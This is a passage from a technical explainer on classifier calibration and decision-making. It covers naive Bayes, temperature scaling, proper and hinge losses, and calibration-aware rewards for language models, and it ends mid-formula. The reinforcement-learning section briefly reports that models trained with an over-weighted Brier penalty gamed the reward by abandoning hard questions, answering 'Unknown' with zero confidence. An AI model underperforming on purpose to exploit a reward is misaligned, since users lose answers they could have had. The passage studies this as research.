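### Naive Bayes and the clue counted ten times

Naive Bayes, one of the oldest classifiers in use, routinely makes the same kind of error as the hypothetical exaggerating forecaster. For each class, it multiplies the overall frequency of the class by the frequency of each observed clue within that class, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1. The results are the true class probabilities if the clues are independent within each class, which they seldom are.

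Suppose that spam and ordinary emails are equally common, and that 80% of the emails containing a certain phrase are spam, which gives odds of 4 to 1. If the data contain this phrase ten times under different names, naive Bayes treats the copies as separate pieces of evidence and multiplies the odds by 4 each time, reaching 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576 to 1. Its forecast is about 0.999999, while the true class probability is still 0.8. The decision is "spam" either way, because repeating a clue that favours one class can only push the forecast further towards that class.

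The copies do harm when other evidence points the other way. If the email also has an independent feature that, on its own, makes it 90% likely to be ordinary, the correct odds of spam are 4 to 9, a probability of 0.31. Naive Bayes gives odds of more than 100,000 to 1 in favour of spam, so it makes the wrong decision.

*On the Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier under Zero-One Loss* (Domingos and Pazzani, 1997) examines how often naive Bayes makes the best decision from wrong probabilities. One of its examples has two equally common classes and two independent clues, one of which appears twice. Let p be the probability of a yes given the repeated clue alone and q the probability given the other. The best decision is yes when q > 1 − p, while naive Bayes predicts yes when q > (1 − p)²/(p² + (1 − p)²). With p = 0.4 and q = 0.65 the two disagree, because the true probability is 0.55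 and naive Bayes gives 0.45. But they disagree on only about 10% of all possible pairs of p and q. Naive Bayes gives the right probability only when p is 0.5 or one of the clues is conclusive.

Under their general condition, naive Bayes makes the best decision for an input exactly when its larger product belongs to the class that is truly more probable (either class will do in a tie). They calculate that this holds in half the volume of the space of possible values, whereas the forecasts are exactly right only on a line through that space, which has no volume. The comparison is correct, but the half is less impressive than it sounds. They note in a footnote that the condition applies to any classifier that compares two scores, and that one with random scores would also be right about half the time.

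Suppose the label is yes only if every one of n yes/no conditions holds, and that all combinations are equally common. The conditions are then not independent among the "no" cases, but Domingos and Pazzani prove that naive Bayes still makes no errors. When all the conditions hold, the answer is certainly yes, yet the formulas in their proof give yes a probability of only 0.75 for two conditions and about 0.503 for ten. Naive Bayes can therefore make perfect decisions even when its forecasts are far too cautious, as well as when they are far too confident.

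The naive Bayes classifier fails on some problems where the label is yes if at least m of n conditions hold. When m is 8 and n is 25, for example, it wrongly predicts yes if only 6 or 7 conditions hold, even after training on every possible case. Domingos and Pazzani found that adding a constant to one class's score, which amounts to moving the decision threshold, removed all such errors in their tests with fewer than 18 conditions.

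They also compared naive Bayes with three more flexible methods on 28 public data sets, training on a random two-thirds of each and testing on the rest, 20 times. Naive Bayes had an average accuracy of 79.1%, compared with 77.2% for the decision-tree learner C4.5, 77.6% for PEBLS, which compares each new case with stored examples, and 76.2% for the rule learner CN2. It was more accurate than C4.5 on 19 of the data sets and less accurate on 9. Naive Bayes did well even though many of the data sets had strongly dependent clues. The average dependence between pairs of clues explained at most 4% of the variation in its advantage over each of the other methods.

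These experiments show that naive Bayes makes competitive decisions, but they can't show that those decisions are Bayes-optimal, because nobody knows the true class probabilities in such data. On a data set of chess endgames, naive Bayes was 88.0% accurate and C4.5 was 99.2% accurate. Where naive Bayes did better, part of its advantage probably comes from small samples. In artificial problems, it beat C4.5 with up to about 1,000 training examples, even though with unlimited data it would still have been wrong in 30–35% of cases and C4.5 would have made no errors.

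Silva Filho and colleagues are less favourable to naive Bayes and write that, with default rules such as a threshold of 0.5, it will often do worse than it could. The two views are compatible. In the 1997 paper, choosing a better threshold on the training data raised naive Bayes's accuracy at recognising poisonous mushrooms from 93.9% to 96.2%, so some of its wrong probabilities had been on the wrong side of 0.5.

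### Dividing every score by the same number

A neural network classifier computes a score z for each class and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each class's probability proportional to e^z. *Temperature scaling* first divides all the scores by a positive constant T, the temperature. Scores of 4, 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. With T = 2 they become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and with T = 0.5 the highest probability is 0.98. Dividing by a positive number never changes which score is largest, so the predicted class is the same at every temperature.

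With two classes, temperature scaling raises the odds to the power 1/T. Counting the spam clue ten times is therefore the same as setting T to 0.1, and setting T to 10 would undo it.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) popularized temperature scaling as a way to correct overconfident networks in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. They measured calibration error by sorting predictions into 15 bins according to the probability of the predicted class, then averaging the gap between that probability and the accuracy in each bin. A 110-layer network that classified small photographs into 100 classes had a calibration error of 16.53%. Choosing the temperature that gave the best log loss on separate labelled data reduced this to 1.26%. The network got 27.83% of the test pictures wrong both before and after. Its decisions were surely not Bayes-optimal, but the experiment shows that identical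 decisions can come with very different probabilities.

An older five-layer network had a calibration error of 4.85% on the same pictures but misclassified 44.92% of them. Guo and colleagues also found that, late in training, a network's error rate on test pictures fell from 29% to 27% while its log loss got worse. They think this happens because a network that already classifies nearly all of its training pictures correctly can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident, but this does not lower its loss on new pictures.

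Other repairs do change decisions. *Histogram binning*, which replaces forecasts by the observed frequencies in each bin, lowered the 110-layer network's calibration error to 2.66% but raised its error rate to 34.78%, because it adjusted each class separately and so could change which class had the highest probability. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that temperature scaling is the only linear transformation of the scores that never changes the predicted class. They also point out that if the network makes no mistakes on the data used to choose T, the log loss keeps improving as T approaches 0, and every forecast goes to 0 or 1. With a small data set this could easily happen by chance, and the problem would not show up as a change in accuracy.

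A single temperature cannot correct every set of forecasts. For the exaggerating forecaster, the best temperature is about 3.7, which turns its forecasts into 0.22, 0.26, 0.74 and 0.78. The average distance from the true values falls from 0.235 to about 0.13, because the forecasts for B and C get much better, while those for A and D get slightly worse. All four forecasts are still wrong, and the decisions do not change.

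### Are current classifiers still overconfident?

Some newer image classifiers err in the opposite direction. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested six networks on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, and found that the three most recent designs were underconfident. One of them, ConvNeXt, classified 86.2% of the pictures correctly and had a calibration error of 0.094. An older design, the Vision Transformer, classified 81.8% correctly and had a calibration error of 0.038. Temperature scaling, which adjusts each network by a single constant, reduced these errors to 0.016 and 0.021 respectively, removing much of the difference in calibration.

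How well that constant works depends on the data used to choose it. When Hekler and colleagues severely degraded the pictures, with blur or noise for example, the temperature chosen on clean pictures made one of the newer networks worse calibrated than it was without it. In medical image data sets, the more accurate networks were also better calibrated, unlike on ImageNet.

Recalibration usually reduces calibration error but may leave much of it. In *Explainable Diabetic Retinopathy Classification Using Vision Foundation Models* (2026), it lowered the error of all nine models on both sets of eye images, but one of the best models improved only from 0.114 to 0.072 on one set and from 0.174 to 0.142 on the other. Further training can improve one measure without improving another. *From Text Decisions to Pixels* (2026) reports that adapting an image classifier to pictures of textures improved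 its log loss from 2.70 to 1.93, while its calibration error rose from 0.191 to 0.204.

Text classifiers with the same accuracy can also differ in calibration. In *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, Cook and Song (2026) asked language models to sort texts into given categories and compared ways of obtaining a confidence for each answer. Several methods had the same average accuracy, 72.3%, but their calibration errors ranged from 0.150, when the models rated their confidence on a five-step verbal scale, to 0.277, when the evaluators treated every answer as certain. The most accurate combination of model and method was right 80.3% of the time with a calibration error of 0.120, while the best calibrated was right 75.1% of the time with an error of 0.053.

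The type of training does not predict the direction of the error either. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared eight pairs of language models before and after training to follow instructions. Calibration was worse after this training in five pairs and better in three. The test used only 500 requests, so small differences between the pairs may be noise.

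### When the wrong probabilities start to matter

The exaggerating forecaster's decisions are optimal for any threshold between 0.4 and 0.6, which is when neither kind of error is more than 1.5 times as bad as the other. It has some regret when one error is between 1.5 and 99 times as bad as the other, and none beyond that, because the model and the best rule then both treat everyone alike.

At equal costs, the model's decisions also remain optimal only as long as the overall infection rate is between 40% and 60%. If the rate rises to 80%, correcting for the new base rate changes group B's true probability from 0.4 to 0.73, but changes the model's forecast from 0.02 to only 0.075. The clinic would keep sending these patients home, with a regret of 0.10, despite using the right formula.

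The errors can also lead to worse decisions when a new action becomes available. If the clinic can refer patients at a cost of 0.3, it should refer groups B and C, but the model's forecasts are so extreme that a clinic relying on them would refer nobody. The average cost would stay at 0.25 when it could be 0.20. If the clinic had to refer a fixed number of patients, the errors would not cause this problem, because it would only need to rank patients by how close their forecasts are to 0.5, and the forecasts for B and C are still the closest.

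Temperature scaling leaves decisions unchanged only when the rule is to pick the most probable class. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, study software that might use a model to decide whether to pay, hold or reject an invoice. The program accepts the model's top option if its probability reaches a threshold, and otherwise passes the case to a stronger model or a person. If the three options have scores of 4, 2 and 0 and the threshold is 0.8, the program would accept the top option at a temperature of 1, where its probability is 0.87, but pass the case on at a temperature of 2, where it is 0.67.

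A rescaling that is harmless when all errors cost the same can cause a serious mistake when costs are unequal. The earlier patient had probabilities of 0.5 for healthy, 0.4 for viral and 0.1 for bacterial, and "bacterial" was the best answer because missing a bacterial infection costs 20 and every other error costs 1. A model with T = 0.5 would forecast about 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02. "Healthy" is still the most probable class, so the model's accuracy is unchanged. But "healthy" now appears to have the lowest expected cost, at 0.86 against 0.98 for "bacterial", although its real expected cost is 2.4.

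## What a model learns when trained to decide and when trained to estimate

Whether anyone can recover true class probabilities from a trained model depends first on the training loss, the penalty that training tries to minimise on average. Some losses reach their minimum whenever the decision is right, so a model can minimise them without containing a usable probability. Others reach it only when the model's scores correspond to the true class probabilities.

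### The best score for one input

Many classifiers compute a real-valued score v and answer yes if it is positive and no if it is negative. If s = +1 when the label is yes and s = −1 when it is no, then sv is positive exactly when the answer is right. For a single input with true class probability η, the question is which score has the lowest expected loss.

The *0–1 loss* counts errors, so only the sign of the score matters. If η is above 0.5, every positive score is equally good, whether it is 0.001 or 1,000.

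The *hinge loss* is max(0, 1 − sv). For scores between −1 and 1 its expected value is

η(1 − v) + (1 − η)(1 + v) = 1 − (2η − 1)v,

which is a straight line in v. If η is above 0.5, the line falls all the way to v = 1. Past that point a right answer already has a loss of 0, while a wrong one keeps getting more expensive, so the expected loss rises again. The best score is therefore +1 when η is above 0.5 and −1 when it is below, however far above or below.

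The *logistic loss*, ln(1 + e^(−sv)), is the log loss of the forecast p = 1/(1 + e^(−v)). The slope of its expected value in v is p − η, which is zero only when p = η, so the score that minimizes the expected loss is the log odds, ln(η/(1 − η)).

The expected value of the *squared loss*, (1 − sv)², has slope 2(v − (2η − 1)) in the score v, so it is smallest at v = 2η − 1.

For the four groups in the clinic, the best scores are:

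| Loss | A (0.1) | B (0.4) | C (0.6) | D (0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | any negative | any negative | any positive | any positive |
| Hinge | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Logistic | −2.20 | −0.41 | 0.41 | 2.20 |
| Squared | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

All four rows lead to the same decisions, but only the last two distinguish C from D. In those rows, one can recover the probability from the score.

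### Losses that recover the best decision

Training rarely uses the 0–1 loss itself, because minimising it is computationally intractable for many families of models. Practitioners minimise a convex substitute instead, and need to know that it leads to the right decisions. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, call a loss *classification-calibrated* if, whenever the probability η of the positive class is not 0.5, the lowest expected loss achievable with scores of the wrong sign is strictly higher than the lowest achievable with any score. The name is unfortunate, because the property has nothing to do with calibrated forecasts. The hinge loss, for example, is classification-calibrated, although the scores that minimise its expected value are not probabilities.

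They prove that a convex loss φ(sv) has this property exactly when φ is differentiable at zero and slopes downwards there. Their counterexample is a loss of e^(−2sv) for wrong answers and e^(−sv) for right ones. This loss is strictly convex and always decreasing, but its kink at zero makes the best score exactly 0 for any η between 1/3 and 2/3. In the clinic, groups B and C would both get 0, so the scores could not determine which of them to treat.

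Classification-calibrated losses also come with a bound on regret, which depends on the excess loss, the amount by which the model's average loss exceeds the lowest possible average. For the hinge loss, the regret is at most the excess. For the squared hinge loss, max(0, 1 − sv)², the regret is at most the square root of the excess. An excess of 0.01 guarantees a regret of at most 0.01 with the hinge loss, but only 0.1 with the squared hinge loss. The two losses are on different scales, so this doesn't show that the hinge loss gives better classifiers. If there is a gap around 0.5, as in the clinic, the squared hinge bound also becomes proportional to the excess.

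### Losses that recover the probability

A loss for forecasts is *proper* if its expected value is lowest when the forecast equals the true class probability η, and *strictly proper* if no other forecast achieves that minimum. The Brier score and log loss are strictly proper. A model that outputs scores also needs a *link function*, an invertible map from probabilities to scores. Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Composite Binary Losses*, call the combination of a proper loss and a link a *proper composite loss*.

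If φ is differentiable, the way back from scores to probabilities follows from setting the slope of the expected loss to zero. The condition is η · φ′(v) = (1 − η) · φ′(−v), and solving it for η gives

η = φ′(−v) / (φ′(v) + φ′(−v)).

For the logistic loss, the formula that converts a score v to a probability is 1/(1 + e^(−v)). For the exponential loss e^(−sv), which underlies the classification method AdaBoost, it is 1/(1 + e^(−2v)). Reid and Williamson stress that any other conversion is inconsistent with the loss. Putting AdaBoost's best score for group D, 1.10, through the logistic formula would give 0.75 instead of 0.9, the same distortion as a temperature of 2.

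With the hinge loss, both slopes are −1 for every score between −1 and 1, so the formula gives 0.5 for all of them. In *Consistency and Finite Sample Behavior of Binary Class Probability Estimation*, Mey and Loog (2020) use a different test and also find the hinge loss unsuitable for estimating probabilities. A loss is suitable only if no score is best for two different values of η, and with the hinge loss +1 is the best score for every η above 0.5.

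Reid and Williamson also extend classification calibration to thresholds other than 0.5. They prove that a loss on forecasts recovers the best decision at every threshold if and only if it is strictly proper. A clinic that might change its costs therefore has a reason to train with a proper loss even if nobody there will ever look at a probability. Kotłowski and Dembczyński (2015), in *Surrogate regret bounds for generalized classification performance metrics*, bound the regret for all costs at once in terms of the excess training loss. For the logistic loss the bound is

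regret ≤ (c_FA + c_M) × √(excess loss / 2).

If the excess loss at an input is ε, the forecast there is off by at most √(ε/2). Multiplying the average forecast error by c_FA + c_M then gives an upper bound on the regret. An excess loss of 0.0002 therefore guarantees a regret of at most 0.02 when both errors cost 1, and at most 0.05 when a missed infection costs 4 and a false alarm still costs 1.

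### Why support vector machines can forget most of their data

The hinge loss has the compensating advantage that it can make a classifier faster to run. A support vector machine minimises the average hinge loss plus a penalty that keeps the score from varying too sharply. It scores a new input by taking a weighted sum of the input's similarities to the training examples, and many of the weights are exactly zero. The examples with non-zero weights are called *support vectors*, and the fewer there are, the faster the classifier runs.

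*Sparseness vs Estimating Conditional Probabilities* (Bartlett and Tewari, 2007) shows that this sparseness and the lack of probability estimates have the same cause. For inputs with a true class probability of 0.9, the best hinge score is +1. The 10% of examples labelled no all pull the score down. Examples labelled yes pull it up with equal force if their scores are slightly below +1, and not at all if their scores are above it. Another 10% of the examples are therefore enough to balance the first, and the remaining 80% get zero weight. With a loss that is smooth everywhere, such as the squared hinge, the best score for these inputs is 0.8. At that score, every example's loss still changes with the score, so every example becomes a support vector.

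They study losses that are zero beyond some score t₀ and have a kink there. Each of these allows one to recover η only between 1 − γ and γ, where γ is a number between 0.5 and 1. It depends on how steep the loss is at two points:

γ = |φ′(−t₀)| / (|φ′(−t₀)| + |φ′(t₀)|),

where the slope at t₀ is the one just to the left of the kink. As the training data accumulate, the share of examples that are support vectors tends to the average over all inputs of

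G(η) = min(1, min(η, 1 − η)/(1 − γ)).

For the hinge loss, γ is 0.5, so G(η) = 2 · min(η, 1 − η) and the share is twice the Bayes error. As an intermediate case, Bartlett and Tewari mix one third of the squared hinge loss with two thirds of the hinge loss. Here γ is 0.75, and the best score is 4η − 2 for η between 0.25 and 0.75, −1 below that range, and +1 above it.

Suppose a problem has continuous inputs, as the theorem requires, and the clinic's four probabilities occur in equal shares. The hinge loss keeps 50% of the examples and recovers none of the probabilities. The mixture keeps 70% and recovers 0.4 and 0.6, but for the other two groups it shows only that η is at most 0.25 or at least 0.75. The squared hinge loss keeps all the examples and recovers all four probabilities.

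If a loss identifies any single probability η₁ below 0.5, all the examples with probabilities between η₁ and 1 − η₁ become support vectors. So a loss that identifies probabilities near 0.2 and 0.8 but not the ones in between would still make every example in that range a support vector.

Mey and Loog mention an old way to get probabilities from a support vector machine, which is to fit a logistic regression to its scores after training. In the clinic example, this could convert a score of +1 into a probability of 0.75, the combined infection rate of groups C and D. It could not give the two groups different probabilities, because both have a score of +1.

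### Proper losses with limited models and limited data

A strictly proper loss is lowest at the true class probabilities, but the model may be unable to output them. Mey and Loog prove that minimising such a loss recovers the true probabilities η if and only if the model family contains η. The choice between two similar losses can determine whether the model recovers them. In their example, the inputs −1, 0 and 3 have true probabilities of 0, 1/3 and 1, and the score must be a linear function of the input. Under the squared loss, the best scores are −1, −1/3 and 1, which do not lie on a line, and the best line gives probabilities of about 0.04, 0.28 and 1. Under the squared hinge loss, any score of −1 or less is optimal when the true probability is 0, and any score of 1 or more is optimal when it is 1, so the line 2x − 1/3 recovers all three probabilities exactly.

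Calibration is a weaker requirement than forecasting the true class probabilities, but minimising a proper loss does not always achieve even that. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) quotes the user guide of scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, as saying that logistic regression gives calibrated forecasts because it minimises log loss, and shows that this is false in general. Suppose that the two labels are equally common, that inputs labelled no are spread evenly from −3 to 1, and that inputs labelled yes are spread evenly from −1 to 3. The true probability of yes is 0 below −1, 0.5 from −1 to 1, and 1 above that. Logistic regression can fit only a smooth S-shaped curve. With unlimited data, the curve with the lowest log loss rises from about 0.19 to 0.81 across the middle region, where the forecast should be 0.5 throughout.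 A model that forecast 0.5 for every input would be perfectly calibrated, but its log loss would be higher.

Błasiok and colleagues show that a model is calibrated if and only if its expected loss cannot be lowered by replacing every forecast p with some other number κ(p). Among inputs with the same forecast, the single forecast with the lowest expected loss is the observed frequency, so relabelling helps exactly when some forecast differs from its frequency. Decision trees, which give one forecast to all the cases in each final branch, should pass this test because training can choose any forecast for each branch. Logistic regression fails it because its family of curves does not include the relabelled versions.

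Real models pass such a test only approximately, so the paper also proves a version that allows for small improvements. Let g be the largest reduction in squared loss achievable by adjustments that change gradually with the forecast. The *smooth calibration error* is then between g/2 and √g. For example, if no gradual adjustment reduces the loss by more than 0.0001, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.01.

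This suggests why some neural networks are well calibrated although their forecasts are far from η. A network can represent a gradual adjustment with a few extra layers, so a network with enough depth and training should already have made any such adjustment that lowers the loss. The argument is partly heuristic, and it concerns the loss on new cases, whereas training reduces the loss on the training data. The older image classifiers that Guo and colleagues studied had fitted small training sets almost perfectly, so their training loss was much lower than their loss on new cases. Błasiok and colleagues expect models trained on very large datasets to avoid this problem.

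The underconfident image networks that Hekler and colleagues tested are hard to reconcile with that expectation. Temperature scaling still helped them, so a simple improvement was evidently possible after training.

### Rewarding a language model for honest confidence

Developers of language models face the same choice between losses. They commonly improve a model's reasoning with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model also states a confidence q, and its answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is p whatever q is, so the reward does not train the model to make q match p.

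The problem is worse when the model's confidence is the probability with which it picks an option. *SanSi* (2026) describes a model that chooses among listed options. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on the most likely option, even if that option is right only 60% of the time. *SanSi* subtracts from the reward the probability the model gave to the chosen option, and training then moves the probabilities in the direction that reduces the Brier score. In three training runs, the calibration error was 0.093, 0.071 and 0.064, compared with 0.099, 0.100 and 0.079 for ordinary supervised training, and accuracy differed by no more than a percentage point.

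For stated confidence, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the Brier score from the usual reward:

reward = correct − (q − correct)², where correct is 1 or 0.

The expected reward is p² − (q − p)². It is highest when q = p, where it equals p², so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, an honest model with a 60% chance of being right would have an expected reward of −0.24, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would earn 0.

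They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. To create real uncertainty, they removed neither, one or both of the relevant paragraphs, each for a third of the questions. The table gives accuracy and calibration error on HotpotQA, and their averages on six other sets of questions.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
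|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right/wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right/wrong reward, plus a second model trained to predict correctness | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Right/wrong reward minus Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained with the right/wrong reward was wrong 37% of the time, and its calibration error and Brier score were also 0.37, which is consistent with a model that claims near certainty about every answer. The new reward almost eliminated the calibration error but lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. Prompting the old model to analyse its uncertainty lowered calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

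On mathematics problems, the calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10, while accuracy was nearly the same (72.9% and 72.7%). The second model, trained only to predict correctness, also reached 0.10 on these problems and was better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained a model of 3 billion parameters with rewards that had the wrong balance between accuracy and calibration. With the Brier score or log loss alone as the reward, accuracy fell to almost zero, as the arithmetic predicts. If the Brier penalty counts double, the expected reward of an honest model is p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 0.5, so the model gains by giving up on hard questions. On the hardest part of HotpotQA,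 accuracy was 9.6% with the double penalty, compared with 21.0% with the right/wrong reward. On the easiest part it was 53.0%, compared with 62.7%. Some models answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The double penalty did almost no harm on one set of mathematics problems but reduced accuracy to nearly zero on another, so we can use the theory to identify risky rewards but not to predict how much harm they will do.

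Tan and colleagues also give the conditions for a reward to be safe. Suppose a right answer with confidence c earns f(c) and a wrong one earns g(c). The slopes must satisfy f′(c)/(1 − c) = −g′(c)/c ≥ 0, which is the condition for a proper loss, and a right answer at the lowest confidence must earn at least as much as a wrong one. Damani and colleagues' reward meets both conditions. The plain right/wrong reward also meets them, but only in the weak sense that it never penalises reporting confidence honestly, and it left the model more overconfident than any other safe reward did.

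Damani and colleagues' reward also links decisions to probabilities. Suppose a user accepts an answer only if the stated confidence is at least t, gaining 1 − t if the answer is right and losing t if it is wrong. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) shows that averaging this gain over all thresholds t from 0 to 1, then doubling it, gives exactly their reward. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same reward from a similar average. Rewarding decisions at a single threshold would only train the model to put its confidence on the correct side of that threshold, whereas rewarding them at all thresholds is equivalent to scoring the probability itself.

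Even with an ideal reward, a model cannot learn to state a confidence it never tries. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that this kind of training learns only from the confidence values in the model's own sampled answers. If a model states 95% in every attempt at a question it gets right 40% of the time, training gives it no evidence that stating 40% would have earned a higher reward.

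## Why calibrated probabilities do not guarantee the best decisions

Contrary to Claim 3, acting on calibrated forecasts as though they were the true class probabilities does not always lead to Bayes-optimal decisions. The constant forecaster is calibrated, but it forecasts 50% for every patient, so a clinic that relies on it has no reason to treat some patients and not others. If the clinic treats everyone, or no one, it is right for 50% of patients, while the best rule is right for 75%.

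The merging forecaster is a less extreme case. It is calibrated and its forecasts vary, but it gives groups A and C the same forecast of 0.35. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the clinic would send home groups A, B and C and treat only D. These decisions are right for 90 + 60 + 40 + 90 = 280 of 400 patients, or 70%. The exaggerating forecaster leads to the right decision for 75%. So Claim 3 is false, and a calibrated model can lead to worse decisions than a badly miscalibrated one.

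### What calibration does guarantee

Calibration guarantees only that treating the forecast as the true class probability is the best policy when no other information is available. Gao, Parameswaran and Peng (2017), in *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting*, prove this for yes/no decisions with unequal costs.

The proof considers one forecast p at a time. A rule that uses only the forecast must treat all inputs with forecast p alike. The average loss of an action on these inputs depends only on the share of them with the label yes, which is p for a calibrated model. The action with the lowest average loss is therefore the same as for a single input whose true class probability is p. This holds for every forecast, so choosing this action each time gives the lowest average loss of any rule that uses only the forecast. With the merging forecaster,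 70 of the 200 patients with a forecast of 0.35 are infected. Sending them all home is right for 130 of them and treating them all is right for 70, so the clinic can make the right decision for at most 70% of patients overall using only the forecast.

Gopalan and Hu state the theorem for any set of actions and any payoffs, and also prove the converse: if taking the forecasts at face value is the best way to use them in every decision problem, the forecasts are calibrated. For example, suppose a model gives the forecast 0.02 to patients of whom 40% are infected, as the exaggerating forecaster does. If the payoffs put the treatment threshold at 0.21, halfway between 0.02 and 0.40, the clinic would send these patients home when it should treat them. *Swap regret* is how much a decision maker could have gained by systematically replacing one action with another. *Testable and Actionable Calibration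 for Full Swap Regret* (2026) describes calibration as the absence of swap regret for everyone who relies on the forecasts.

Calibrated forecasts also correctly predict how well the resulting decisions will turn out. A clinic that believed the merging forecaster would expect to be wrong for 35% of the patients in A and C, 40% in B and 10% in D, an average of 30%, and its actual error rate would be 30%. A clinic that believed the exaggerating forecaster would make better decisions, with an error rate of 25%, but it would expect an error rate of only 1.5%.

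The guarantee weakens gradually as forecasts become less calibrated. Gopalan and Hu show that if payoffs are between 0 and 1, acting as if the forecasts were correct loses at most twice the average gap between forecast and observed frequency, compared with the best use of the same forecasts. For the near-miss forecaster, the average gap is 0.055, so the loss can be at most 0.11, and it is actually 0.10.

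### Calibration loss, grouping loss and noise

A forecast can differ from the true class probability for two reasons, and the squared error separates them. Let c(p) be the observed frequency of yes among the inputs with forecast p. The expected squared error of the forecasts, which is the Brier score, is then the average over all inputs of

(f(x) − c(f(x)))² + (c(f(x)) − η(x))² + η(x)(1 − η(x)).

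The first term is the *calibration loss*, which recalibration removes. The second is the *grouping loss*, the variance of the true class probabilities among inputs with the same forecast. The third is irreducible noise, which depends on the inputs, not the model.

*Calibrating sufficiently* gives a short proof that the expected squared error splits into three parts. The error f − y equals (f − c) + (c − η) + (η − y). When this sum is squared, the products of different terms average to zero, because the labels at an input x average to η(x), and the true class probabilities of the inputs with forecast p average to c(p). The average of (c − η)² is the grouping loss, a name the paper credits to Kull and Flach. The paper also notes that Murphy and Winkler had already observed in 1977 that forecasts with no calibration loss can still have grouping loss. The log loss splits into the same three parts,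 with a different measure of distance.

The table below shows the parts for each of the five forecasters. The last column is the error rate when the clinic treats the forecasts as true probabilities and all errors as equally bad.

| Model | Calibration loss | Grouping loss | Noise | Brier score | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0.165 | 0.165 | 25% |
| Exaggerating | 0.076 | 0 | 0.165 | 0.241 | 25% |
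| Merging | 0 | 0.031 | 0.165 | 0.196 | 30% |
| Near-miss | 0.006 | 0 | 0.165 | 0.171 | 35% |
| Constant | 0 | 0.085 | 0.165 | 0.250 | 50% |

The exaggerating and near-miss forecasters have no grouping loss, because they give each group its own forecast. Recalibration would turn either of them into the exact forecaster, but it would not change the merging and constant forecasters, which are already calibrated.

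In *Beyond calibration*, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) point out that a model can be calibrated, make the best possible decisions at one threshold and still have the wrong probability for every input. For example, a model that forecast 0.25 for groups A and B and 0.75 for groups C and D would be calibrated and classify 75% of patients correctly, but each forecast would be off by 0.15.

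### Splitting the regret

The Brier score does not measure how much these errors harm a particular user's decisions. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) therefore splits the regret of a yes/no rule into two parts. The *miscalibration regret* is the expected cost of acting on the forecasts as they are, minus the expected cost of acting on the recalibrated forecasts. The *grouping regret* is the expected cost of acting on the recalibrated forecasts, minus that of making the Bayes-optimal decisions. Neither part can be negative, because acting on the recalibrated forecasts is the best use of the original ones, and no rule does better than the Bayes-optimal one.

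Miscalibration regret has an exact formula. For inputs with forecast p, it is

(c_FA + c_M) · |c(p) − t| if p and c(p) are on opposite sides of the threshold t, and 0 otherwise.

This is the regret identity for single inputs, applied to a set of inputs that all get the same decision. At equal costs, the exaggerating forecaster has no miscalibration regret. If a missed infection costs 4 and a false alarm costs 1, the formula gives the regret of 0.25 found earlier, all of which comes from group B.

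Moving the threshold is an alternative to recalibration. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that it works equally well if the observed frequency never falls as the forecast rises. With the exaggerating forecaster, a clinic that should treat everyone with a true probability above 0.2 can treat everyone with a forecast above 0.015. The near-miss forecaster does not meet this condition, since 60% of the patients with a forecast of 0.49 are infected but only 40% of those with 0.51. No single threshold on its forecasts gives the right decision for more than 70% of patients, whereas replacing each forecast with the observed frequency raises this to 75%.

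### How much grouping can cost

Grouping regret arises when inputs with the same forecast need different decisions. Suppose c(p) is below t, so the recalibrated rule says no to all the inputs with forecast p. At each input where η(x) is above t, it loses (c_FA + c_M) · (η(x) − t), and elsewhere it loses nothing. The positive part of any number is half the sum of the number and its absolute value, so the average loss is

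½(c_FA + c_M) × (average of |η(x) − t| − |c(p) − t|).

The same formula holds when c(p) is above t. The part in brackets compares the average distance of the true class probabilities from the threshold with the distance of their average from it. These distances are equal when all the probabilities are on the same side of the threshold, so the grouping regret is then zero however much the probabilities vary.

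Nobody can evaluate this formula on real data, because η is unknown. Perez-Lebel and colleagues instead derive bounds from two quantities that an evaluator has some hope of estimating, the observed frequency c and the variance V of the true class probabilities among inputs with the same forecast. The upper bound is

½(c_FA + c_M) · (√(V + (c − t)²) − |c − t|).

The bound follows from the formula above because an average distance is never larger than the root mean squared distance, which here is √(V + (c − t)²). The regret equals the bound when all the true class probabilities are equally far from the threshold.

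The lower bound is

(c_FA + c_M) · max(0, V − V_min),

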